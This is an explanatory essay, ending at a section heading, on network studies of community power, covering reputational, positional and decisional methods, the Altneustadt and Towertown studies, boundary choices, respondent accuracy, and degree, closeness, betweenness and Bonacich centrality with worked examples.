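# Network Studies of Influence in Towns, and Whether They Can Locate Influence Among People and AI Systems

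## Why researchers began to map ties among a town's leaders

Community power research, a branch of sociology and political science, studies who decides what happens in a town, such as whether the council builds a bypass or whose houses are demolished for a shopping district. In the 1970s a few sociologists began to map the ties among a town's leading people or organizations. They recorded which of them talked to, paid or trusted which others, and asked whether those at the centre of the map also had the most influence. An actor's influence is the difference between what a group decides and what it would have decided without that actor. Researchers can't rerun a council vote with one person removed, so they have always relied on indirect measures of influence, and they have mostly disagreed about which measures to trust. Researchers could map people who depend on AI systems, and AI systems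 that depend on each other, in the same way. Whether that would be worth doing depends partly on how well the maps worked in towns.

Formally, a town's voters elect a mayor and a council, who govern it. In *Who Governs?*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1961) explained why this does not settle who actually governs. Nearly every adult in New Haven, Connecticut, could vote, but in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held almost a third of the city's assessed real estate. Education and access to officials were unequal too. Votes might count for a great deal or very little in such a place, and reading the city charter is not enough to find out which.

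### Asking, listing and tracing

Floyd Hunter, a social worker turned sociologist, studied influence in Atlanta by asking people who the city's leaders were. His book *Community Power Structure* (1953) calls the city "Regional City", and G. William Domhoff describes the procedure in *Atlanta*, a long defence of Hunter. Hunter collected lists with 175 names of business, government, civic and society leaders, and fourteen well-informed professionals picked out the top people. He kept the forty with the most votes and managed to interview twenty-seven of them, asking who the most important leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and what the two main issues before the city were. This reputational method measures influence reputation, which is how often informed people name an actor as influential.

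Most of the people named were owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the big downtown firms, who lived in the same neighbourhood and sat on each other's boards. Hunter described them as overlapping "crowds" rather than a single pyramid, with the bankers leading on one matter and the utility men on another. A leader's reputation could depend on the question the interviewer asked. Most of the leaders called the chairman of Coca-Cola the most important man in Atlanta, yet 21 of the 27 thought the chairman of Georgia Power & Light was the best person to head a new policy committee. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local business to his subordinates.

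Political scientists objected that Hunter's method had built in its result. Somebody had to choose the judges, the wording of the questions could steer the answers, and a person might be named only because of newspaper publicity or one well-known success. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, objected more basically that no finding could count against the theory of a hidden elite. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can posit a covert group behind them, and if that group doesn't rule either, another group behind it. Domhoff fairly answers the narrower charge about Hunter's method by pointing out that interviewees were free to name people who were not on the list. Only five such people received four or more nominations, and Hunter added all five. This shows that the list was open, but it is weaker evidence that the list was right, because the judges had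 chosen the people who confirmed it.

Listing who holds high office takes relatively little work. The best-known example is national: C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956), about the people at the top of American corporations, government and the military. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, sums up this positional method as the question "who sits?" If one group fills far more of the seats than its share of the population, the researcher infers that the group is powerful. The material is in libraries and public records, so a single project can cover thousands of people. But this method is also the most clearly circular, because someone who starts from a list of offices will find office-holders and miss the party fixer with no title. The researcher also has to assume that office-holders use the power their positions give them. Dahl and the other "pluralists",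 political scientists who held that influence in American towns was spread over many groups, stressed that you cannot tell from policymakers' backgrounds and careers which policies will result. Mills himself regarded positions as only one part of the problem.

Dahl's own remedy was to follow decisions. In New Haven, he and his colleagues traced who had successfully started or vetoed proposals in three areas: party nominations, public education and urban redevelopment. Each contested decision is an issue, and researchers using this decisional method identify who won. Dahl found that only a small number of people had much direct influence, but voters had a good deal of indirect influence because elected leaders kept guessing at what constituents would accept. He found no sign of a secret committee of the rich. None of the fifty prominent participants he interviewed hinted at one, and the pattern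 of leadership had changed within a few years, from separate leaders running separate areas before 1953 to a broad coalition around an elected mayor.

Dahl's critics argued that his own method was circular too. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, observed that sociologists regularly found concentrated power while political scientists found dispersed power, and concluded that both sides worked with assumptions that "predetermine their conclusions". A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) described what the decisional method omits. Some matters never become issues because a town's prevailing values and procedures confine debate to "safe" questions, and people can manipulate those values and procedures to keep it that way. A researcher who samples from open disputes cannot see this happen. Counting participation is also biased,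 because many people take part in something, so if taking part is influence, every town will look pluralist. A record of wins can mislead as well, since a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will win every time, whether or not the president has power over it.

Atlanta offers a partial test of how much the choice of method mattered, because the political scientist M. Kent Jennings followed Hunter's study of the city with his own in 1964. By Domhoff's account, Jennings's list of reputed leaders included 23 of Hunter's top 27, and Jennings concluded that most of the people on his list had been influential in at least one area of decision. A 1963 study of Dallas reached the same conclusion by all three methods. Domhoff is a partisan in this dispute, and the pluralists answered that Southern cities were unusual. Still, the overlap makes it hard to believe that each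 method simply produces its own elite. It doesn't address nondecisions, because a comparison with decisions can cover only matters that were decided.

### An elite study that was not in the proposal

Franz Urban Pappi knew this dispute from teaching Hunter and Dahl, who were required reading in the seminar on local communities that he began in Munich in 1964, as he recalls in his memoir, *Themenschwerpunkte einer Wissenschaftlerlaufbahn* (Pappi, 2015). In the spring of 1970, when he was at the University of Cologne's archive of survey data, he won funding to study a single German town. He planned to meet Edward Laumann, an American sociologist who had recently published a book on social stratification in cities, while attending a summer course in Ann Arbor, Michigan. When he arrived, he learned that Laumann had already left to spend his sabbatical at Pappi's archive in Cologne.

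The two began working together when Pappi came home. His proposal had not included a study of leaders. Pappi writes that they added one to test whether network analysis could describe a town's power structure and explain how its collective decisions turned out.

The mathematics came from Michigan, where Frank Harary, a mathematician, and Dorwin Cartwright, who led a research centre on group behaviour, had shown how to apply graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines between them, to social relations. They published the method with Robert Norman in *Structural Models* in 1965. Laumann had attended their seminar, and he recommended the book to Pappi as preparation.

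Such a map could add to asking, listing and tracing partly because it records a social structure, which the two men defined in their 1976 book *Networks of Collective Action* as "a persisting pattern of social relationships among social positions". Laumann (2006) repeats the definition in *A 45-year Retrospective on Doing Networks*. A position is distinct from whoever occupies it, and the pattern persists between decisions. A researcher can therefore record the pattern without asking who won, then check whether it explains who did. Researchers using the decisional method can't make this check, because they infer influence from the same outcomes they would need it to explain.

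Dahl had come close to the idea. One arrangement he considered for New Haven was a "coalition of chieftains", in which several leaders bargain more or less as equals. He wrote that any hierarchy among them might rest almost entirely on one leader's central place in the network of communications. Researchers could check this claim with a record of who communicates with whom.

Laumann and Pappi treated each kind of relation as a separate structure and did not expect to find one master network. They mapped regular discussion of town affairs separately from private contact, and the maps could differ. For example, people who command others tend to avoid close friendship with them, so ties on a map of authority would tend to be missing from a map of friendship. Laumann also insists that a missing relation matters as much to theory as one that exists.

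A survey done once shows the pattern of ties at only one date, so calling the pattern "persisting" assumes that it lasts. Looking back over his career, Laumann conceded that his data had "a strong static bias" and that he had been remiss in collecting information on how ties changed.

### Reading a small map

Suppose a researcher asks a mayor, a banker, a party chair, a newspaper editor and a union leader whom they regularly go to about town affairs. The researcher draws a dot for each of the five and an arrow from each person to everyone that person names. If the mayor and the banker name each other, the party chair names the mayor, and the editor and the union leader both name the party chair, the drawing has five arrows.

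Each dot is a node, which stands for an actor. Each arrow is a tie, a recorded relation between two actors. The arrows here show who named whom, so they have a direction. The party chair named the mayor, for example, but the mayor did not name the party chair. Ties can also be payments, or officials whom two organizations share. A tie through a shared official has no direction, so it is drawn as a plain line.

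Density is the number of ties on the map divided by the number possible. Each of the five people could name four others, so there are twenty possible ties. The map has five, so its density is 5/20, or 0.25.

A path is a chain of ties that leads from one node to another. The editor can reach the banker in three steps, through the party chair and then the mayor, but no path leads from the banker back to the editor. The number of steps on the shortest path is the path distance, which Pappi and Laumann wanted for every pair of leaders. They therefore needed a clear rule about who was in the network. If the researcher left out the party chair, the editor and the union leader would appear to have no path to anyone, but only because of that omission.

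### Power as the other side's dependence

A map like this shows who is connected to whom, but not why a connection should give one person power over another. The explanation that fits it best, Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), is older than the network studies. Emerson thought that research on community power had started from a mistaken view of power as something a person has, which left researchers to rank the people who had it. Because someone may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, he considered it empty to say that X has power without saying over whom.

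He put dependence in its place. Dependence is how much one actor needs what another provides, given the alternatives it has. In Emerson's version, A's dependence on B rises with A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become available elsewhere, with the cost of going elsewhere taken into account. He used the words "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional", but added that the exact form was a question for research and that he was committing himself only to the directions. Power is then the same quantity seen from the other end:

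Pab = Dba

The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. If a home builder badly wants a loan and only one lender is available, that lender has great power over the builder, but less if a second lender becomes available.

Two parties usually depend on each other. Emerson calls the difference in their dependence a power advantage, and it can be zero even when each party has a lot of power over the other. When it is not zero, he expects pressure to reduce it. The weaker party can want less or find other suppliers. It can also make itself more valuable to the stronger party, for instance by conferring status, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them.

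Among the five dots, the editor can reach the mayor only through the party chair, so an editor who needs the mayor's attention depends heavily on the party chair. A new arrow from the editor to the mayor would reduce that dependence, although the tie between the editor and the party chair would be unchanged. The dependence would also drop if the editor stopped caring what the mayor thinks, but then nothing on the map would change. A network map can show some of the alternatives people have, at least those inside its boundary, but not how much they want what they are trying to get.

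Power in Emerson's sense is also a potential, visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. It is power over a particular actor, whereas influence is an effect on what the whole town decides. The party chair might have complete power over the editor and still lose the vote on the bypass. Researchers therefore had to find out whether people on whom many others depend get their way in collective decisions. They did so mainly in two places, known by the pseudonyms Altneustadt and Towertown. In Altneustadt, a small West German city, the project sampled 820 residents and 46 members of the local elite in 1971, by Laumann's count, and he and Pappi could compare the leaders' positions with their reputations. In Towertown, in the American Midwest, sociologists mapped the ties among organizations instead of individual leaders.

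## Choosing the members and recording their ties

No town keeps a list of the people who matter in its affairs, so the researchers in Altneustadt and Towertown had to make their own before they could ask who was tied to whom. All their later calculations depend on whom they listed and how they asked.

### Listing Altneustadt's leaders

*Gemeindestudie Jülich (Elite)* (Pappi, 1971), the archive record of the leadership survey, identifies Altneustadt as Jülich. It shows that the researchers chose the 46 leaders by position and reputation. Interviewers went through a standardized questionnaire with them in March and April 1971.

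Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, sets out the steps for selecting members by position. The researcher decides roughly how many people the study can include and which sectors of society to cover, picks the most important organizations in each sector, and then identifies the top posts in those organizations and the people who hold them. Pappi (1981), in *Die Netzwerkanalyse als Methode zur Untersuchung der Struktur kommunaler Eliten*, a conference paper on the reasoning behind such studies, says that a researcher can usually do all this without interviewing anyone. He put the party groups on the council and the municipal administration at the core of the local elite because they carry out the tasks of the town as a whole. Around them he placed business, schools and churches, and clubs and associations, whose leaders spend most of their time on other things.

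Hoffmann-Lange points out that the positional method has no rule for how many sectors to include or how far down the hierarchy to go. This matters even more for a network than for an ordinary survey. A researcher who lists ten bankers and two trade unionists has already set the number of possible ties, before any interviews, at ninety among the bankers and two among the unionists.

People in top posts may also take little notice of each other. To find out whether they formed a social system, with at least some mutual awareness, Pappi proposed using the old reputational question, in which the researcher asks everyone on the positional list who else on it is generally influential. He interpreted the answers as naming the people one has to reckon with when the town decides something, so he counted anyone whom other members named as part of the elite. He rejected influence on actual issues as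 the test because he wanted to measure structure independently of the decisions.

In *Elite Study Reutlingen*, Siewert (1980) combined position and reputation in the same way to choose 104 leaders of another West German city in 1975. Hoffmann-Lange also favours combining the two, because this gives a single criterion for membership, which positions alone do not.

If people whom nobody names are dropped from the list, one of the later tests becomes harder to interpret. The comparison of position with reputation then covers only people who have some reputation, and a relationship that holds among all office-holders may look weaker among those who remain. Pappi's question is only about people already on the list, so a party fixer with no title stays off it.

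### Organizations based elsewhere

Organizations outside a town make many of the decisions about it. Pappi starts with where an organization has its headquarters. A firm or authority based in the town depends on the town, whatever else it does, and so belongs to the local system. An organization based elsewhere is harder to classify if it can still affect local decisions, for instance by giving orders to a local office. Pappi then asks whether it decides for all towns of a certain kind or for this town alone. The researcher would leave out a ministry that sets one class size for every school in the state. If the same ministry decides whether this particular town gets a new secondary school, the researcher can't exclude it from the outset.

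This rule is usable, but it is easier to apply to decisions than to organizations. The ministry in the example does both things, so it would be inside the network boundary for one issue and outside it for another. Pappi accepted something close to this when he wrote that a researcher who studies a single decision has to reconsider where the boundary lies, because people from outside the elite will take an interest and try to influence the result. He conjectured that these newcomers would fit into the existing power structure without changing it.

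*Interorganizational Resource Links in Towertown, U.S.A* (Andrews and Herzberg, 1985) describes a city of 32,000 people, sixty miles from a large metropolitan centre, with a state university of almost 24,000 students. Sociologists from the University of Chicago identified 109 formal organizations there. They selected organizations by type, so an organization did not need a reputation for influence to be included. Among businesses, they included every manufacturer with more than 20 employees, along with banks, law firms, savings and loan associations and business groups. They also included unions, churches, service clubs, city government departments, parties and other political bodies, the local press and radio, and health, welfare and educational institutions.

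Outside ownership did not disqualify an organization either. The best-documented network covers 73 of the 109 organizations. *Categorical Data Analysis of Single Sociometric Relations* (Fienberg and Wasserman, 1979), which reanalyses this network, classes 27 of the 73 as "extralocal", meaning that people outside the community own them. These include several factories, the state university, the highway authority and most of the individual churches.

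The 36 organizations missing from this network are a third of the original list, but more than half of the possible ties involve at least one of them. There are 11,772 possible directed ties among all 109 organizations (109 × 108), and only 5,256 among the remaining 73 (73 × 72).

Each of these organizations is a corporate actor, which the researcher treats as a single dot, whether it is the state university or a small law firm. Somebody has to answer on the organization's behalf. *Networks of Collective Action* (Laumann and Pappi, 1976) mapped corporate actors in Altneustadt as well as individual leaders. By 1981 Pappi preferred to make statements about whole sectors, because a researcher can compare the position of business in two towns but not the position of a particular banker. He warned that a sector is a sensible unit only if it can act as one. Politics is the sector most likely to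 fail this test, since parties are by definition lasting coalitions against each other.

### Boundaries that members recognize and boundaries that analysts set

The two lists rest on different ideas of what a network is. Laumann, Marsden and Prensky call these ideas realist and nominalist in their chapter *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (2021, first published in 1983). A realist looks for a boundary that the members recognize, as members of a club do. A nominalist sets a boundary that suits the research question, whether or not anyone inside it is aware of it.

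Pappi's reputational question leans towards realism, because the leaders' own answers help determine who counts as a leader. The Towertown list is nominalist. The minister of a Lutheran church there, for example, may never have thought of his church as part of a network that includes the highway authority and a maker of music equipment. *On Network Theory*, a later paper on the field's basic concepts, attributes some of the confusion about what a network is to the clash between these two views. For a nominalist, a boundary can't be false, so the researcher has to defend it by showing that it suits the question.

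Position is one of three ways of setting a boundary that Marin and Wellman (2011) take from the 1983 chapter. Another is to include whoever took part in certain events. Hoffmann-Lange describes how Laumann and the sociologist David Knoke did this for American energy and health policy. They listed organizations that appeared in congressional testimony, newspapers and registers of lobbyists, and added others that experts had nominated at least five times. Such a list can include an outsider who takes part in only one dispute, but like the decisional method, it can miss an organization that keeps a matter from becoming an issue. The third way is to follow ties outwards from a few starting members, which tends to miss anyone with no tie to them.

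Nowell, Velez and colleagues warn in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains* that network measures are highly sensitive to these choices. Fienberg and Wasserman, who were mainly interested in the statistics, provide a good example. They fitted a model to the Towertown network of 16 businesses to predict which businesses pass information to which others. The model uses only the number of ties each business sends and receives and a general tendency to reciprocate. When they rounded the predictions to yes or no, 45 of the 240 were wrong, and 22 of those errors involved one firm, the Farm Equipment Company.

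The model predicted that this company would exchange information with the banks and law firms, but it did so with the six other manufacturing and supply firms and the radio station. The company was not locally owned and stood on the outskirts of town, and Fienberg and Wasserman suggest that it may have had no use for local financial or legal advice. When they removed it and refitted the model, the model made 27 errors in 210 predictions. They also found the remaining 15 firms better integrated than before, although the ties among them had not changed.

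### Asking about contact

Laumann and Pappi recorded business contact, social contact and discussion of community affairs as separate ties in Altneustadt. The same interview covered the leaders' own influence, the time they spent on town matters, their memberships and offices, and their views on four topics, including municipal reorganization and attracting industry. Interviewers also asked the leaders what positions they thought other people and groups took on these topics. Siewert's questionnaire in Reutlingen likewise recorded private conversation, business conversation and friendship separately.

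Asking all the questions in one interview saves time and money, but one answer may affect another. A leader who thinks the mayor is the most influential person in town may be readier to recall, or to claim, regular contact with the mayor. The mayor's central position in the network and high reputation would then match partly because the same people reported both.

The Towertown researchers asked each organization which others it relied on for information about community affairs, and to which it would "be likely to pass on important information". Fienberg and Wasserman reproduce both questions. Only the second question is hypothetical, but the researchers treated answers to both as reports of the same kind of tie. If the bank said it would be likely to pass information to the newspaper, or the newspaper said it relied on the bank, they recorded a tie from the bank to the newspaper.

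This rule counts a tie if either side reports it. The alternative is to count a tie only when both sides report it, and the choice can change a map a great deal. Suppose that a town has 100 real ties and 900 possible ties that don't exist, and that each side independently remembers a real tie 70% of the time and reports a non-existent one 5% of the time. A researcher who accepts either side's report records 91 of the real ties and about 88 false ones. A researcher who requires both reports records only 49 of the real ties but only about two false ones. Most possible ties in a large network don't exist, so even a small tendency to exaggerate can add many false ties to a map if one report is enough.

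The rule also affects how to interpret reciprocity. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 Towertown businesses, 43 had information going both ways, 6 had it going one way and 71 had none. A two-way tie does not necessarily mean that both organizations recognized the relationship. If the radio station named the bank in answer to both questions, the map would show information going in both directions even if the bank never mentioned the station. Some of the symmetry may therefore come from organizations that gave the same names twice.

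Researchers can require both people to confirm a tie only when both have answered. Hoffmann-Lange reports that researchers interviewed 2,341 of 3,941 German national leaders in 1995, a response rate of 59.4%, which would be acceptable in many surveys. But if those leaders had been a network, and refusals were unrelated to who was tied to whom, both people would have answered in only about 35% of the pairs.

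Researchers also choose how many names a respondent may give. Fienberg and Wasserman note that a study's design very often fixes this number. If each of 46 leaders had to name exactly three people, the map would contain 138 of 2,070 possible ties, a density of about 0.07, however closely the leaders worked together. Everyone would also appear equally outgoing. The map could still show who received many nominations, but a busy leader's fourth contact would look the same as someone the leader had never met. Without a limit, a talkative respondent can look better connected than a careful one. Recording a tie when either person reports it makes this worse, because the talkative respondent's claims then add ties to other people too.

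### How money, information and support overlap

The Towertown researchers recorded flows of money and support as well as information. Galaskiewicz and Marsden (1978), in *Interorganizational resource networks*, asked how far the three coincide among the 73 organizations. Adding up their cross-tabulation, which Fienberg and Wasserman reprint, gives these totals for the 2,628 pairs:

| Resource | Pairs with flows both ways | Pairs with a flow one way | Pairs with no flow |
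|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Information | 495 | 306 | 1,827 |
| Support | 219 | 391 | 2,018 |
| Money | 79 | 359 | 2,190 |

Galaskiewicz and Marsden found reciprocity strongest for information and weakest for money. Among pairs with any flow of information, it went both ways in 62%. The equivalent figure was 36% for support and 18% for money. This makes sense, since a firm that gives to a charity doesn't expect money back.

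They then looked at "multiplex" patterns, in which two resources flow in the same direction, and "exchange" patterns, in which one resource flows out and another comes back. Both were common in the raw counts. When one organization sent money to another, it also sent information in 57% of cases and received information back in 60%, compared with 25% across all possible ties. Support went the same way as money in 44% of cases and the opposite way in 34%, compared with 16% across all possible ties.

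Because the resources overlap, some of these patterns could be by-products of others, so Galaskiewicz and Marsden used statistical models that estimate the patterns together. They found the multiplex pattern for all three pairs of resources, but found exchange only between information and money and between information and support. The support that flowed back to organizations that had given money is therefore probably a side effect of other patterns, such as the tendency of supporters to support each other. Two-way information and two-way support also reinforced each other.

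From this they suggested that information plays a crucial role in the other flows and may be a precondition for more elaborate networks. The counts better support a weaker claim, that information usually accompanied the other resources but wasn't required for them. Money or support passed in at least one direction between 807 pairs, and 317 of those pairs, or 39%, reported no flow of information about community affairs. Some of them may have talked without reporting it, but such unreported talk would have to be very common for information to have been a requirement. A survey done once also can't show whether the talking or the money came first.

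Treating all the pairs alike is also a problem, because a bank and a law firm may not deal with each other as two churches do. Fienberg, Meyer and Wasserman (1980), in *Analyzing Data from Multivariate Directed Graphs*, refitted the models and argued that further interpretation makes little sense without allowing for differences among the organizations. They divided the 73 organizations into 16 businesses, 24 political organizations, 21 voluntary associations and 12 service organizations. A model in which the groups differed only in how many ties they sent and received did not fit well. The fit improved when they let ties within groups follow a different pattern from ties between groups, so an average over all 73 organizations hides some differences in how the resources combine.

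Fienberg and Wasserman also found that public organizations were more likely than private ones to receive support, and that organizations with outside owners were unlikely to send money. So an organization can be prominent on one of these maps and marginal on another, and a researcher who merged the three would miss this difference.

### What respondents remember

All these ties come from what people said. In the late 1970s the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard, the mathematical modeller Peter Killworth and the statistician Lee Sailer began checking such answers against records of contact. They studied groups whose communication they could log or observe, such as amateur radio operators and office staff, and asked members whom they had communicated with and how much. The answers matched the records so poorly that the three concluded people do not know, with acceptable accuracy, whom they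 have talked to over a given period.

If they were right about every kind of question, mapping Altneustadt from interviews would have little point. Linton Freeman, A. Kimball Romney and Sue Freeman gave a partial answer in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy* (1987). They had attendance records for a university seminar series and asked respondents to recall who had come to a particular session. Respondents made many mistakes about that session, but their answers reflected who usually attended much more accurately. They tended to "remember" regulars who had stayed away that day and to forget occasional visitors who had come.

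This is encouraging for the town studies, because researchers looking for lasting relations ask about what usually happens. The Towertown question about which organizations one relies on does this, as does a question about regular discussion. But the same bias probably makes the mapped ties look more orderly than they were. If people add regulars and forget occasional contacts, an established inner circle will look denser than it was, and someone who made two decisive telephone calls in a year may not appear at all. We can't tell from the seminar how large this effect is among politicians and bankers, who also have reasons to exaggerate or conceal their contacts.

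### Missing actors and missing ties

Researchers can study the effect of gaps in network data by creating some on purpose. In *On the Robustness of Centrality Measures under Conditions of Imperfect Data* (2006), Stephen Borgatti, Kathleen Carley and David Krackhardt generated random networks on a computer and calculated each actor's centrality, meaning how prominent its position is. They then deleted or added actors and ties at random and recalculated. Accuracy declined gradually as the errors increased, and the pattern was much the same for the common measures of centrality.

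That is reassuring about small random errors, but a town is not a random network, and the gaps in its data are seldom random. In *Network Sampling Coverage II* (2017), Jeffrey Smith, James Moody and Jonathan Morgan removed actors from real networks and found that the bias was generally worse when the missing actors were central. Central people are plausibly also the hardest to interview, since they have the least time and perhaps the most to hide.

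The effect of leaving out a member depends on which one it is, as the 16 Towertown businesses show. Fienberg and Wasserman print the whole table of 92 information ties, so readers can delete a business and recalculate the results. The Second Towertown Bank has one tie in each direction, both with the local radio station, WTWR. Deleting the bank removes two ties and raises the density from 0.38 to 0.43. The radio station has 13 ties in each direction. Deleting it removes 26 ties, lowers the density from 0.38 to 0.31, and leaves the Second Towertown Bank with no ties. The First Towertown Bank, which had received the most ties after the station, then ranks first.

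The effect of losing the station also depends on why it is missing. If it had been on the list but refused to answer, the either-side rule would have kept every tie to it that another business reported. But the other 15 businesses' answers could not have added the station if the researchers had left local media off the list.

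## Calculating position, and when a central position gives power

Once the members and their ties are in a table, a researcher can calculate who is well placed. The answer depends on what the researcher means by "well placed", and five actors in a line are enough to show how much:

F1 – E1 – D – E2 – F2

Each dash is a tie without direction. D is tied to both Es, each E is also tied to the F on its side, and each F has only that one tie. The letters come from a bargaining experiment that Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi published in 1983. The people in D's place did not get the best deals, even though D is the best place to be by most measures.

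### Drawing short paths as short distances

In Altneustadt, Laumann and Pappi worked from the path distance between each pair of leaders. For the line, the path distances are:

| | F1 | E1 | D | E2 | F2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| E1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| E2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| F2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

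The line has only ten pairs of actors. Altneustadt's 46 leaders form 1,035 pairs, and few people could find a pattern in a table of that size. Laumann and Pappi turned such tables into pictures with smallest space analysis, a technique developed by Louis Guttman, a specialist in measuring attitudes. A computer program gives each actor a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the order of the path distances as closely as possible. Two leaders who are three steps apart should end up farther from each other than two leaders who are two steps apart, but it doesn't matter by how much. The program also calculates how badly the picture breaks this order. The technique is called "smallest space" because the researcher uses the fewest dimensions that give a tolerable fit.

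The five actors need only one dimension, because evenly spaced points along a line reproduce the order perfectly. Most networks need more. Suppose a leader has ties to six people who have no ties to each other. All six should be closer to the leader than to one another, but this is impossible on a flat sheet, because some two of them will always be at least as close to each other as one of them is to the leader. A flat picture of a town's elite will therefore usually misplace somebody, quite possibly the person with the most scattered contacts. A position near the middle is good evidence of short paths only if the fit is good.

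### Three ways of being central

In 1948 the psychologist Alex Bavelas suggested that people who were central to a small group's communications would have more influence on the group. In the experiments that followed, people could send messages only along certain lines, and the most central person typically became the leader. Later experiments gave less consistent results, and researchers invented more and more measures of centrality. In *Centrality in Social Networks* (1978), Linton Freeman complained that many of these measures were so complex that it was hard to discover what, if anything, they measured.

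Freeman started from the one case everybody agreed on. In a star, where one actor has a tie to each of the others and the others have no ties to each other, the actor at the hub is the most central. The hub has the most ties, is closest to everyone, and lies between the most pairs of other actors. Freeman made each of these properties into a separate measure.

Degree is the number of actors with whom actor k has a tie. If a(i,k) is 1 when i and k have a tie and 0 when they don't, then

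degree(k) = Σ a(i,k), summed over every other actor i.

Closeness uses the path distances d(i,k). In a network of n actors,

closeness(k) = (n − 1) / Σ d(i,k),

which is 1 for an actor with a direct tie to everybody and falls as the average distance grows.

Betweenness counts the pairs of other actors whose shortest path runs through k. Some pairs have several equally short paths. If g(i,j) is the number of shortest paths between i and j, and g(i,j;k) is the number of those that pass through k, then

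betweenness(k) = Σ g(i,j;k) / g(i,j), summed over every pair that does not include k.

D has a betweenness of 4 because it lies between F1 and E2, F1 and F2, E1 and E2, and E1 and F2. The full results are:

| Actor | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D | 2 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Each E | 2 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Each F | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

A researcher who uses degree assumes that only direct contact matters. D and the Es therefore have the same degree, although D can reach the far end of the line in fewer steps. Freeman treated degree as a sign of how active someone could be in communication. To compare networks of different sizes, he divided degree by its largest possible value. The Towertown radio station exchanged information with 13 of the 15 other businesses in its network, so its relative degree was 0.87.

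Freeman gave two reasons for using closeness. News that starts with a close actor reaches everyone sooner, and a close actor relies on fewer people to pass messages along. Both reasons depend on the assumption that messages take the shortest path and that every step takes the same time or effort. Closeness also requires a path between every pair of actors. Freeman worked through all 34 networks that five actors can form, and in 13 of them he could not calculate closeness because at least one actor was cut off from another.

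Betweenness is for cases where a go-between can withhold or distort what passes through. But Freeman's formula ignores any path even one step longer than the shortest, so a go-between whom others could easily avoid may still get a high score. It also treats equally short paths as equally likely to be used, though a banker with two such paths to the mayor would presumably use the one he trusted. An actor's betweenness can also change a great deal because of a tie between two others. If F1 and F2 form a tie, the line becomes a ring in which all five actors have a betweenness of 1, so D's score falls from 4 to 1 although D's own ties have not changed.

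Freeman defined these measures for ties without direction, but many of the ties in the town studies have a direction. For degree, the researcher can count ties sent and ties received separately. Pappi proposed measuring a leader's power status by the number of ties received on a map of who named whom as influential. Betweenness is harder to adapt, but White and Borgatti (1994) extended it to one-way ties in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*.

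Freeman also measured how far a single actor dominates a whole network. He added up the differences between the highest score and everyone else's, then divided by the largest total possible, which only a star reaches. The star scores 1, and a ring, where everyone is equal, scores 0. The line of five scores 0.17 on degree and about 0.42 on both closeness and betweenness. Researchers could use this score to compare a town with one central leader to a town with several, as long as they used the same measure for both.

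### Counting the standing of one's contacts

Degree treats a tie to a well-connected person and a tie to an isolated one as equal. In 1972 the sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed a measure in which an actor's centrality is proportional to the sum of its contacts' centralities. It became the standard measure in research on companies that share directors. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, then proposed a more flexible version:

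cᵢ = Σ Rᵢⱼ (α + βcⱼ), summed over every other actor j.

Here cᵢ is the score of actor i, and Rᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have a tie and 0 if they don't. The constant α only sets the scale. The important choice is β (beta), which determines how the scores of an actor's contacts affect its own. When β is zero, scores are proportional to degree. Central contacts raise an actor's score when β is positive and lower it when β is negative.

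The two Es have the same score, as do the two Fs, so with α set to 1 the line gives three equations:

D = 2 + 2βE

E = 2 + β(D + F)

F = 1 + βE

Solving them for three values of β gives:

| Actor | β = −0.3 | β = 0 | β = +0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D | 1.10 | 2.00 | 4.38 |
| Each E | 1.51 | 2.00 | 3.97 |
| Each F | 0.55 | 1.00 | 2.19 |

D's score minus E's is β/(1 − 3β²). For this network, Bonacich would keep β between about −0.58 and +0.58, a range in which the denominator is positive. So D leads whenever β is positive, and E leads whenever it is negative. The network is the same in every column, and only the assumption about whether a well-connected contact helps changes.

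A positive β can be read as the probability that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. With α set to 1, an actor's score is the expected number of messages that the actor causes, directly or indirectly. D and E both send two messages directly. At the second step, D's contacts could send four more messages and E's could send three, so with β at 0.3 the expected numbers are 1.2 and 0.9. D's number is higher because both of its contacts have two ties, whereas one of E's contacts is an F with only one. These counts include messages that contacts send back to the original sender, who learns nothing from them, so the score measures message traffic better than it measures how many people hear the news.

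The size of β determines how far from an actor the researcher looks. Bonacich gives the example of an office where A has one subordinate, B, and B has two of their own. If only direct subordinates count, B outranks A. With α at 1, B's score stays at 2 and A's is 1 + 2β, so A moves ahead once β exceeds 0.5, which means B passes on more than half of A's orders. Bonacich was answering a critic who had said that such measures would rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president.

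When β is negative, E has the highest score because one of its two contacts, F, has no other contact. Both of D's contacts are also connected to someone else. The calculation applies Emerson's idea that a person's power lies in another's dependence on them to every actor in a network at once. The scores are then meaningful only in comparison with each other, and no longer represent an expected number of anything.

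Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, warn against using the 1972 measure on one-way ties when nobody names some of the actors, and they offer an alternative that works in such cases. Bonacich also made clear that his scores reflect only positions in the network. They leave out contacts beyond its boundary, the quality of people's information and the value of what they have to trade, so they can be badly misleading when actors differ in these ways, as people in a town nearly always do.

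### Why the middle of the line got poor deals

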